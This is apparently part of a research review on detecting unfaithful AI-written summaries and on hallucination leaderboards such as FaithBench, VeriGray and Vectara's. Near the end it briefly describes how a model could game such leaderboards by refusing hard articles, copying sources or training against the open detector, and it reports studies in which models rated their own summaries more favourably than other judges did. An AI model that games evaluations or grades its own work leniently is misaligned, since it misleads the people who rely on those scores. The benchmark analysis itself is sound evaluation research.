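| o3-mini-high | No | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B | No | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
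| AlignScore-large | No | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |

GPT-4o scored about 20 points lower on FaithBench than its average on the other three collections. Bespoke-MiniCheck and o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, had not helped to select the passages, but their scores also dropped, by 24 and 17 points. The selected summaries therefore seem to be hard for detectors in general, as in the example with easy and hard summaries. AlignScore was already close to chance on two of the other collections, so its 50% on FaithBench adds little evidence.

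The highest score in the original study, 62.3%, came from RAGAS, a method that used GPT-4o to split each summary into separate statements and check them one at a time. That was 6 points higher than GPT-4o scored when judging whole summaries with the simple prompt. A similar method, TruLens, got 61.1%. When Bao and colleagues scored the two methods on individual sentences, both fell to 50%. The methods had some ability to detect that a summary contained an error, but were no better than chance at finding the sentence it was in. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which treated any sentence a method hadn't checked as accepted.

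### Showing the judge other people's corrections

Tamber and colleagues also raised detectors' scores on FaithBench considerably with a method called FaithJudge. In this method, a model judges one summary after reading the other nine summaries of the same passage, along with the errors people marked in them and the labels they chose.

With this help, o3-mini-high reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, up from 63.3%, 67.4% or 68.8% without it, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o rose from at most 65.9% to 79.5%. With the examples, o3-mini-high flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%).

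The improvement of at least 15 points must come from the examples, because the model and the summaries were the same. The examples could have helped by showing where summaries of a passage tend to go wrong. A judge that has seen someone mark the false link between the song and the album only has to check whether the next summary repeats it. GPT-4 improved by 6.5 points on SummEdits with similar help, when it could see the original summary. The examples also show how strict the annotators were. And if people had found errors in most of the other summaries, the judge could guess that this one had an error too. Examples from other passages would show the annotators' standard without pointing to the errors, so comparing results from the two kinds of examples would help separate these effects.

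More examples made the judge much better at catching errors and only slightly more likely to flag faithful summaries. If the examples had just made it more likely to flag any summary, false alarms should have risen about as fast as correct detections.

The help made less difference on the easier RAGTruth summaries, where o3-mini-high improved from 80.3% to 84.9%. On FaithBench, it improved from 65.2% to 77.6% when benign and questionable summaries counted as unfaithful, so the score of 84.0% also depends on leaving those summaries out.

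The differences can be small. In an example published by Tamber and colleagues, a news story about a chemical plant described the chemical paraxylene as "reportedly carcinogenic", but Grok 3's summary called it "carcinogenic". FaithJudge detected this change. It also flagged the summary for describing the plant as moving from the city of Xiamen, when the plant had only been "slated for" Xiamen. The second flag is debatable, since the story also says the local government decided to "relocate the factory".

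Annotated examples like these are rarely available outside a benchmark, because someone must first annotate other summaries of the same document. Nobody has done that for a new report or yesterday's meeting, and doing it would take much longer than checking the one summary needed. FaithJudge is useful for what Tamber and colleagues designed it to do, which is to test new writers on a fixed set of documents. The scores without examples are a more relevant measure of how well o3-mini-high checks an unfamiliar summary.

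### Trained detectors since 2025

Developers have also trained detectors specifically for this task. FaithLens, by Si and colleagues, is a version of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B that gives a verdict and an explanation. Its training had two stages:

1. *Imitation.* A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for existing pairs of documents and claims. The researchers kept an example only if the verdict was correct, the explanation made the small model more confident of the correct answer, and the example also helped with a varied set of other cases. This reduced 52,000 examples to 28,000.
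2. *Reinforcement learning.* FaithLens earned a reward for each correct verdict, and another if its explanation led an untrained copy of Llama to the correct verdict. A third reward was for using the required format.

FaithLens had an average macro-F1 score of 86.4 across 12 test sets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 76.1 for GPT-4o and 56.3 for Llama before training. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful cases. On the four sets made up of summaries, FaithLens averaged about 84 and GPT-5.2 about 81. Checking 1,200 claims cost 10 cents with FaithLens and about 15 dollars with GPT-5.2.

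These scores come from a cleaned version of the test sets, which Si and colleagues used because 9.1% of the original cases were ambiguous and 6.6% had wrong labels. Removing ambiguous cases raises scores, whereas FaithBench lowers them by selecting cases on which detectors disagree. They didn't test FaithLens on FaithBench, so the gap between 86 and the scores in the 50s and 60s is weak evidence of how much detectors have improved.

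Eleven of the 12 sets come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests how well detectors judge whether documents support statements. On 15 November 2026, the top five detectors on its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, had average balanced accuracies between 78.5% and 79.5% on the original labels. All five were "decision models", a type of model released in 2026 that answers a question with a probability instead of text. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max ranked first. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, reported 79.5% for their system, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose model.

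On the leaderboard's summaries of full-length CNN articles, the top five scored only 63.9% to 67.6%, even though these summaries weren't chosen because detectors disagreed on them. One of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson used caught 21 of the 57 unfaithful CNN summaries when it judged each summary as a whole. Their combined system, which checks a summary's parts separately, caught 33 and wrongly flagged 5% of the faithful ones. With only 57 unfaithful summaries, the size of that improvement is uncertain.

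## GPT-5 as a writer and as a checker of summaries

FaithBench scored GPT-4o as both a writer and a detector, but GPT-4o had helped select the passages. VeriGray, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, tests OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles without that problem. About 6% of the sentences GPT-5 wrote were unfaithful. As a detector, it caught 71% of the unfaithful sentences from all the writers and wrongly flagged about 6% of the faithful ones.

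If GPT-5 catches its own errors as often as other models' errors, deleting every sentence it flags would cut the unfaithful share of its summaries from 6% to about 1.9%. This would also remove more faithful sentences than unfaithful ones.

### The passages and the labels

VeriGray's passages come from FaithBench, which Bao and colleagues built from passages on which the detectors disagreed, so models probably make more errors summarizing them than summarizing ordinary text. Ding and colleagues dropped passages that contradicted themselves and cases where the summary was more than half as long as the passage. They kept the remaining FaithBench summaries but discarded their labels, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The resulting dataset has 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences in total.

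Two graduate students labelled the sentences by following a decision tree. They first decided whether a sentence stated any fact, then whether the document supported it. For supported sentences, they decided whether the support was explicit. For the rest, they decided whether the document contradicted the sentence, whether outside knowledge supplied the missing support, or neither. They had to cite a reliable web page whenever they relied on outside knowledge.

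In the formal definitions, *D* is the document, *E* is outside knowledge and *s* is the sentence. *D* ⊨ *s* means the document entails the sentence, and ¬*s* is the sentence's negation.

| Class | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D states an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but the support isn't explicit | 13% |
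| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | About 3% |
| Fabricated | D entails neither s nor ¬s, and adding E doesn't make s follow | 12% |
| Out-Dependent | D alone doesn't entail s, but D and E together do | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different classes | Under 1% |
| No-Fact | s states no fact | The rest |

Knowledge of the language doesn't count as outside knowledge, so a summary can replace "close" with "shut" and still be explicitly supported. In the swimming pool story, "the vote was not unanimous" would be implicitly supported, because Ana Reis voted against the closure. The building date in summary C would be Out-Dependent if a reliable source confirmed that the pool dates from 1974, and fabricated otherwise.

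The paper's example of an Out-Dependent sentence comes from a summary of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article says that he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket when he got his first in 1963, and that he earned his sixth in 1986. The summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times, which follows only if the reader knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket. A golf fan might not notice that the article never mentions this.

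The definitions assume that the document and outside knowledge don't conflict, so they don't cover documents containing false claims, such as those Zahraei and colleagues used to test whether models report claims they disagree with.

### Error rates of the writers

Across all the models that wrote summaries, about 15% of sentences were unfaithful, meaning they either contradicted the source or were fabricated. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 32%. GPT-5 had 6%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest, 3%.

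The difference between GPT-5 and Claude could easily be due to chance. FaithBench had ten writers, and Ding and colleagues added three. If all thirteen contributed about equally, each wrote about 157 of the sentences, so GPT-5's 6% would be nine or ten sentences and Claude's 3% about five.

GPT-5's error rate also depends on whether Out-Dependent sentences count as errors. Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences together made up 16% of the sentences by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 each, the highest share of any writer. Few sentences in the benchmark were ambiguous, so most of that 16% must have needed outside knowledge. If the source itself had to support every statement, GPT-5's error rate would be around 20% instead of 6%. The difference may not matter to a reader who wants a correct account of the Masters, but it should matter to someone using the summary as a record of what the article said.

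Fabricated sentences were about four times as common as contradicting ones. In 2026, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* found a similar imbalance, using GPT-5.5 as the detector. On average, 14.7% of the sentences in a browser's news summary were unverifiable and 2.5% contradicted the article.

One unfaithful sentence didn't make the next one noticeably more likely to be unfaithful. Ding and colleagues checked for this because earlier work on question answering had found that a model's first mistake can lead it to invent further details to support it. The errors therefore seem to occur independently, so about 27% of GPT-5's five-sentence summaries should contain at least one.

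Researchers have found lower error rates on other kinds of text. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of model-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues (a different group from the Asgari and colleagues who tested Sonnet 5.5 on SummEdits). Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% were unfaithful. They considered 44% of those errors serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

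### Scores of the detectors

Each general-purpose model received the document, the summary, one sentence from that summary and short definitions of the seven classes. It had to break the sentence into separate facts and then choose a class. For the main score, Ding and colleagues left out the Out-Dependent, Ambiguous and No-Fact sentences and counted any answer other than the two supported classes as a flag.

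They didn't report false alarm rates, but these follow from recall and balanced accuracy:

false alarm rate = 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy

For GPT-5, this gives 1 + 0.710 − 1.650 = 0.060, or 6%. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sentences that were unfaithful.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 4.8% |
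| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% | 6.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 did badly because it missed most of the unfaithful sentences. The recall figures are consistent with a total of 300 unfaithful sentences, of which DeepSeek-V3 caught 64 and GPT-5 caught 213. But DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged only about seven faithful sentences, compared with about 92 for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, caught three times as many unfaithful sentences as DeepSeek-V3, with about as many false alarms as GPT-5.

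With three relevant snippets retrieved from web pages for each sentence, GPT-5 caught three more unfaithful sentences and wrongly flagged about 20 fewer faithful ones. Its Out-Dependent labels also became more precise, so some of the earlier false alarms were probably supported sentences that it had thought needed outside knowledge. However, the snippets came only from pages that the annotators had saved for Out-Dependent sentences, so searching the whole web would probably help less.

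The main score makes the task easier by leaving out unclear sentences. Ding and colleagues also calculated a *ranking loss* that leaves out only No-Fact sentences. It covers every pair of sentences in which one is more faithful than the other, on a scale from Contradicting (least faithful) to Explicitly-Supported (most faithful). A detector loses one point for ranking a pair in the wrong order and half a point for giving both sentences the same verdict. The loss is the total points lost divided by the number of pairs.

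GPT-5's ranking loss was 32.1%. Guessing would give 50%, but a yes-or-no detector can't reach zero, because it can't rank two sentences that it accepts. Based on the share of sentences in each class, a detector that accepted exactly the supported sentences would lose about 17%. GPT-5 therefore got a little over halfway from guessing to perfect, compared with about two-thirds of the way on the main score. All the general-purpose models recognized few of the Out-Dependent sentences and mostly classified them as supported.

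### Letting GPT-5 check its own summaries

Suppose GPT-5 writes 1,000 sentences, 60 of them unfaithful, and then checks them as accurately as it did in VeriGray. It would flag about 43 of the unfaithful sentences (0.71 × 60) and 56 of the faithful ones (0.06 × 940). Only about 43% of its flags (43 of 99) would be correct.

Deleting all 99 flagged sentences leaves 901, of which 17 (about 1.9%) are unfaithful. This removes more than two-thirds of the errors, but also 6% of the faithful sentences. If errors and false alarms are spread randomly across summaries, the share of five-sentence summaries containing an error would fall from 27% to about 8%, but about a quarter of all summaries would lose at least one faithful sentence.

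The share of correct flags falls as the writer gets better. The table applies GPT-5's detection rates to writers with different error rates.

| Text to be checked | Unfaithful sentences | Flags that are right | Unfaithful after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's summaries | 32% | 85% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5's summaries | 6% | 43% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries | 3% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Clinical notes | 1.47% | 15% | 0.5% |

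This explains why GPT-5's precision of 69.8% in VeriGray doesn't apply to its own summaries. In the main score, 300 of about 1,800 sentences were unfaithful, nearly three times GPT-5's own rate. The last row is the most speculative, because GPT-5's detection rates on clinical notes could be quite different.

Reviewing the flagged sentences would be better than deleting them all. A person would read about 10% of GPT-5's text and could remove the same 43 errors without losing any faithful sentences. Ding and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach, in which people check every sentence that the detector doesn't label as explicitly supported. With retrieval, GPT-5 gave that label to over 60% of sentences, so people would have to check up to 40% of the text. Fewer than 4% of the sentences labeled as explicitly supported were unfaithful.

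The 1.9% also excludes sentences that need outside knowledge. If GPT-5 accepted even half of the unclear sentences it writes, about 12% of the text left after deletion would be ambiguous or go beyond what the document supports.

### Whether GPT-5 catches its own mistakes

The calculation assumes that GPT-5 catches its own errors as well as it catches those of other writers. VeriGray probably contains only about ten unfaithful sentences by GPT-5, too few to test this assumption well. If GPT-5 caught its own errors only half as often, about 4.2% of the sentences left after deletion would be unfaithful, and only 27% of its flags would be correct.

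There is some reason to worry about GPT-5.4 both as a writer and as a checker of summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues had five leading models of 2026 rate summaries written by people and by the models themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. The other four models rated human summaries 0.34 points higher for faithfulness than GPT-5.4's, on average. The difference shrank to 0.23 when the average included GPT-5.4's ratings of its own work.

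One judge out of five can move the average by 0.11 points only if its ratings are about 0.55 points more favourable than the others' (5 × 0.11). The same calculation gives 1.15 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.3 for Kimi-K2.5, the smallest of the five differences. Generous judges who rate every summary higher may explain part of these differences, but the published averages moved in the same direction for all five models.

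*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports no such bias. It compared a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge with human annotators on the model's own outputs and GPT-5-nano's, and concluded that the judge wasn't simply favouring its own model family. The judge gave verdicts on errors, which is closer to what GPT-5 did in VeriGray than giving a rating from 1 to 5. But both models were small, and the full human check covered only 150 examples.

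A model can also miss its own errors without favouring its own style. If it misread "its eighth defence" while writing, it could misread it again while checking, even if it didn't know who had written the summary. The most useful test would take a few hundred human-labelled errors by one model and compare how often that model and an equally good detector catch them.

### How far to trust the labels

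GPT-5 also helped to correct the labels. After the two annotators had finished, five models, including GPT-5, judged the sentences that weren't labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Whenever any model disagreed with a label, the annotators looked at the sentence again. This probably fixed mistakes, but it also let GPT-5's disagreements influence the labels. An error that the annotators and all five models missed would have stayed in the data.

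Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much such a review can raise a detector's score in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* Two of the researchers reconsidered disputed labels in two older collections of news summaries, with access to the models' explanations. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose by 4.3 and 2.3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 8.5 and 3.8 points. The smaller gain for each model is partly an estimate, because the researchers reviewed only 100 of the 242 disputed cases in that collection.

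The reviewers didn't simply defer to the models. When only GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the original label, they sided with it in 8% of cases in one collection and 30% in the other. When both models disagreed with the label, they sided with the models in 71% and 87% of cases. No second group reviewed the same cases without seeing the explanations, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better labels and how much from persuasion. In VeriGray, an effect of similar size would inflate GPT-5's balanced accuracy by a few points.

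Even after this review, the labels contained mistakes. Ding et al. thank a colleague for correcting "dozens of annotation errors", and the fourth version of their paper, from 29 December 2025, has new results based on updated labels. The main score includes only 300 unfaithful sentences, so dozens of wrong labels could noticeably change recall.

### Other standards and newer models

GPT-5 did much worse at detecting unfaithful statements under a stricter standard. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, and 70.3% of the summaries contained at least one unfaithful statement. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on single sentences was between 58.6% and 60.6%, depending on which definitions the prompt gave, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 58.4% and 62.5%.

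These scores are more than 20 points below GPT-5's 82.5% in VeriGray. The experts counted errors such as presenting two turns of a conversation in the wrong order, and were fairly strict about changes in meaning. Ramnath and colleagues also had no class like Out-Dependent to exclude borderline additions from the score. But the different standard can't explain the whole gap, because giving GPT-5 the experts' error definitions raised its score by only 2 points over a basic prompt.

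Few studies from 2026 test the same model as both writer and checker, and none seems to report both a newer model's error rate when writing summaries and its recall and false alarm rate when checking human-labelled ones. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) used six models to both write and judge Arabic summaries, but these included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

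Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing current models in both roles. In 82.5% of pairs, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of people about which of two summaries was more faithful. The other four models agreed in 73.4% to 81.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these judges were useful but far from perfect, much like GPT-5 in VeriGray. People also rated the faithfulness of the same models' summaries, but a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show what share of the sentences was wrong.

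The researchers also had each model check its own draft for inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements, and then revise it. On 120 documents, people preferred the human summary for faithfulness 68% of the time when the models wrote normally, 64% after self-correction, and 65% when the models instead listed the main claims and their evidence before writing. Self-correction therefore helped about as much as more careful planning. The improvement is smaller than one might expect from removing two-thirds of the errors, although a preference for human summaries can also reflect differences other than the number of unfaithful sentences.

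## Leaderboards that use a detector to score the writers

Labelling summaries by hand, as people did for FaithBench and VeriGray, takes too long to keep up with new models, so public leaderboards use a detector to count the writers' errors. Vectara launched one in November 2023, and by 2025 it covered more than 130 models. The company sells the detector that scores the summaries and a tool that corrects them, and it promotes both next to the results. One of Vectara's own models ranked fifth in August 2025.

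### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Each writer gets the same articles and the same prompt, which asks for a concise summary based only on the passage. Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as unfaithful, whether it scores 0.49 or 0.02. A writer's *hallucination rate* is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

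Vectara says the leaderboard uses the commercial version of HHEM, but Tamber and colleagues say it uses the open version, which scored close to chance on FaithBench. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source a Deep Dive* reports that a later commercial version beats the open one on recall, precision and balanced accuracy.

The original test set had 1,000 short documents, mostly news. Half had fewer than about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer. On 12 August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed more than 40 models with hallucination rates below 3%. A difference of one percentage point between two models meant about ten summaries. The ranking was also a poor guide to general ability. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model, had a lower rate (3.7%) than Claude Opus 4.1 (4.2%).

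### The newer, harder articles

In November 2025, Vectara introduced a new set of over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. In the new prompt, Vectara also tells models not to infer anything and to keep each summary under 20% of the article's length.

| Writer | Original articles, August 2025 | New articles, November 2025 |
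|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not yet released | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not yet released | 13.6% |

Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch and did almost as well as on the original set, so the change didn't affect all models equally. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, wasn't among the 25 models with the lowest rates.

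### Whether reasoning models do worse

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, often had higher rates than similar models without reasoning. On the original articles, DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen's reasoning model QwQ had a rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's models, with 2.4% for o1 and 1.5% for GPT-4o.

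These pairs differ in more than reasoning. QwQ's summaries averaged 202 words and Qwen2.5-32B's averaged 68, so QwQ produced about three times as much text that could contain a mistake. Comparing different settings of one model is fairer, and those comparisons on the same leaderboard show no consistent harm from reasoning. GPT-5's rate was 4.9% with minimal reasoning and 1.4% with high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 4.4% without extended thinking and 4.5% with it.

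In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Vectara reports that when it put R1's reasoning into V3's prompt, V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. Asking V3 to think step by step, without R1's reasoning, lowered it to 1.5%. Vectara concluded that reasoning probably wasn't the main cause of R1's hallucinations and suggested that R1 was "overhelping" by adding relevant facts that weren't in the source. For example, an article said that police had found "plants" in a grow house, and R1 wrote that they had found a cannabis grow house.

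Five people then reviewed 50 pairs of summaries, one from R1 and one from V3, where HHEM had flagged only one in each pair. They judged 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's unfaithful. However, 33 of R1's errors were benign, meaning true or reasonable additions, compared with 7 of V3's. That leaves 13 summaries from R1 and 12 from V3 with more serious errors, so almost all of the difference in this sample came from additions that a reader might welcome. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate how often either model makes errors overall.

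The size of the difference also depends on the detector. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* used both HHEM and pairs of general-purpose models to judge the same writers.

| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Pairs of general-purpose models | 3.1% to 4.4% | 2.0% to 3.0% | 0.9% to 1.4% | 1.4% to 1.9% |

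With general-purpose judges, R1's rate was less than a third as high, and o1 did better than GPT-4o instead of worse. These judges seem to have counted most benign additions as faithful. On the 50 R1 summaries that people reviewed, HHEM agreed with them 88% of the time and a general-purpose judge with a simple prompt only 14%. A program that called all 50 summaries unfaithful would have agreed with people 92% of the time, more often than HHEM did, though Vectara presents the comparison as a reason to prefer HHEM.

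*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) looked at hallucination more broadly and found that models trained on example answers before reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less, while those that skipped either stage hallucinated more. The paper notes that R1 had better reported results on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. R1 may therefore have become better at recalling facts but more likely to add them to summaries.

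### Leaderboards with other judges

Vectara also has a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, which shows a judge people's corrections of other summaries of the same text. It covers FaithBench passages and three tasks from RAGTruth: summarizing articles, answering questions and describing businesses. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.8% for a later version of R1, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. HHEM had given R1 a higher rate than GPT-4o on the original articles, 7.7% compared with 1.5%.

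Tamber and colleagues compared both leaderboards' rankings of the ten FaithBench writers with a ranking based on human labels. Ten writers form 45 pairs, and a random ranking would put about half of those pairs in the wrong order. The HHEM leaderboard got 16 wrong and FaithJudge got 6 wrong. But FaithJudge had an advantage because it scored the same summaries that people had labelled, while the HHEM ranking came from the full set of articles.

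FACTS Grounding, a Google leaderboard, uses general-purpose models to judge whether a response to a request about a document stays within that document, so it covers more than summaries. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *FACTS Benchmark Suite Setting a New Standard for LLM Factuality*, the original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Judges from three companies should limit any preference for one company's models, including Google's own.

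A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gave grounding scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.7% for Grok 4. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were effectively tied. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reported 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 first, with 76.2%. The top scores are lower than in 2024, probably because the test changed rather than the models getting worse.

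### Copying and very short summaries

Vectara acknowledges that a writer could get a perfect score by copying the article, but argues that a model that did this would do badly at everything else. The new 20% limit rules out copying a whole article but not its opening sentences. Vectara also says that its leaderboard doesn't measure the quality of summaries, and recommends using it alongside other tests.

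A writer can also avoid errors by refusing difficult articles. Vectara originally dealt with this by comparing models only on the 831 documents that all of them had summarized. It now calculates each model's error rate from the articles that model summarized, and publishes the share each model answered. Suppose a writer would make errors on 10 of 100 articles but refuses 5 of those 10. Even a perfect detector would then measure an error rate of 5.3% (5 of 95) instead of 10%. This writer would still have met the 95% minimum answer rate for Vectara's chart of the 25 best models at launch.

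Short summaries are harder to guard against, because a summary can be short for good reasons. If 2% of a writer's sentences are unfaithful and the errors are independent, about 6% of its three-sentence summaries and 10% of its five-sentence summaries will contain an error. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1's summaries averaged 107 words and Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 65. Vectara publishes these averages but doesn't adjust its error rates for length.

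The other two leaderboards check for unhelpful responses. FACTS Grounding first checks whether a response adequately addresses the request, which makes it harder to score well with evasive answers. FaithJudge counts a response as an error if it fails to summarize the article meaningfully. A poor score on either leaderboard can therefore reflect unhelpful responses as well as unfaithful ones.

Developers could also train a model to score well on the detector. The open version of HHEM makes this easier, since anyone can download it and use its scores as a reward. Vectara keeps the new articles private, so developers cannot train on them directly, but they can still train a model to get higher HHEM scores.

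### How detector errors distort a writer's score

A detector's mistakes affect the measured rate in two ways. Missed errors lower it, and false alarms raise it. If *p* is the true share of unfaithful summaries, *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is its false alarm rate, the measured rate *m* is

m = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a detector has 70% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. A writer with a true error rate of 6% would have a measured rate of 8.9% (0.06 × 0.70 + 0.94 × 0.05), and a writer with a true rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 6.3%. The first writer makes three times as many errors, but its measured rate is only 1.4 times as high. A writer that made no errors would still have a measured rate of 5%.

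If *r* and *f* are known, solving for *p* gives the true rate:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

For the second writer, this is (0.063 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when their test is imperfect.

The term *r* − *f* equals twice the detector's balanced accuracy minus 1, and it is the fraction of a true difference between writers that remains in the measured rates. In this example it is 0.65, so a four-point difference shrinks to 2.6 points. The open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 64.4% on RAGTruth summaries, which gives 0.29, so a ten-point difference would shrink to about 3 points. At a balanced accuracy of 50%, *r* equals *f*, so the formula divides by zero and the detector's flags give no information about the writer.

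The correction also fails when *r* and *f* come from a different kind of text. On FaithBench, FaithJudge had a recall of about 81% and a false alarm rate of about 13%. With those values, the correction would turn Gemini 2.5 Flash's measured rate of 6.3% into an impossible true rate of about −10%. FaithJudge must raise fewer false alarms on the full leaderboard, which also includes easier texts from RAGTruth.

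The detector's error rates can also differ between writers. Suppose 4% of each of two writers' summaries are unfaithful, and the detector catches 70% of these for both writers. If it wrongly flags 3% of one writer's faithful summaries and 8% of the other's, their measured error rates will be 5.7% and 10.5%. A leaderboard would rank them far apart even though they are equally faithful.

On the original articles, HHEM seems instead to flag too few summaries. The lowest rate in August 2025 was 0.6%, so HHEM can have raised very few false alarms on that model's summaries. But it probably missed many errors by other models. FaithBench's 75 passages came from these articles, and people found clearly unfaithful and unwanted content in 30 of GPT-4o's summaries of them. HHEM flagged 1.5% of GPT-4o's summaries on the leaderboard, or about 15 out of 1,000. If the leaderboard scored the same summaries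 as FaithBench, HHEM caught at most half of GPT-4o's unfaithful summaries, even if the other 925 were all faithful.

Small errors in the estimated false alarm rate matter more as writers improve. For the writer with a measured rate of 6.3%, assuming 4% false alarms instead of 5% raises the corrected rate from 2% to 3.5%, and assuming 6% lowers it to 0.5%. To measure a false alarm rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 7,300 faithful summaries. Adding more articles to a leaderboard reduces random variation in the measured rates but doesn't correct the detector's errors.

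Vectara defends automatic scoring partly by arguing that a detector is much easier to build than a writer that never hallucinates. That may be true, but such a detector can still be too inaccurate to rank good writers. A detector that catches 70% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones would report error rates of 5.7% and 6.3% for writers whose true rates are 1% and 2%. If it wrongly flagged one writer's summaries even slightly more often than the other's, the order could reverse. A more reliable approach would be to have people label a random sample of each writer's flagged and accepted summaries, and to estimate its error rate from those labels.

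## Which errors detectors miss

Correcting a leaderboard for its detector's mistakes works only if the detector misses about the same share of every writer's errors. But detectors catch some kinds of error far more often than others. They usually flag an added "not" or an invented detail that looks unfamiliar. They often miss a detail attached to the wrong event, a true statement that the source doesn't contain, or an important fact that the summary leaves out. A writer that mostly makes the kinds of error detectors miss will look more faithful than it is.

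### Changed details and added negations

In 2023, Laban and colleagues tested 17 language models on FactCC, a set of one-sentence news summaries with simple planted errors. They used 25 summaries for each of five types of error. On average, the models caught 56% of negated sentences, 49% of changed numbers, 45% of changed dates, 44% of changed names and 39% of changed pronouns, such as calling Mary Berry "he".

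These averages include weak models that hardly flagged anything, such as LLaMA 13B, which caught only 10% to 14% of each error type. The stronger models showed smaller differences between types and a slightly different order. GPT-4 caught 84% of changed numbers, 82% of negations and 74% of changed pronouns.

SummEdits, with its subtler edits to longer summaries, gave a similar picture. The table shows balanced accuracy.

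| Type of edit | Example | GPT-4 | Average of 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added negation | A sales agent who quoted prices gives information on plans "but not on pricing" | 92.7% | 69.7% |
| Invented fact | The Mill Street pool gains a building date of 1974 | 87.0% | 64.1% |
| Changed entity | An alliance with the Volscians becomes one with the Romans | 82.2% | 61.4% |
| Antonym | "Limited" training data becomes "abundant" | 81.3% | 62.9% |

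Laban and colleagues suggested that entity changes and antonyms are harder to detect because they alter a true statement more subtly. In the swimming pool story, a detector that captures only the main point can reject "the council did not vote to close the pool", but rejecting "the pool will close in June" requires matching the month to the right event.

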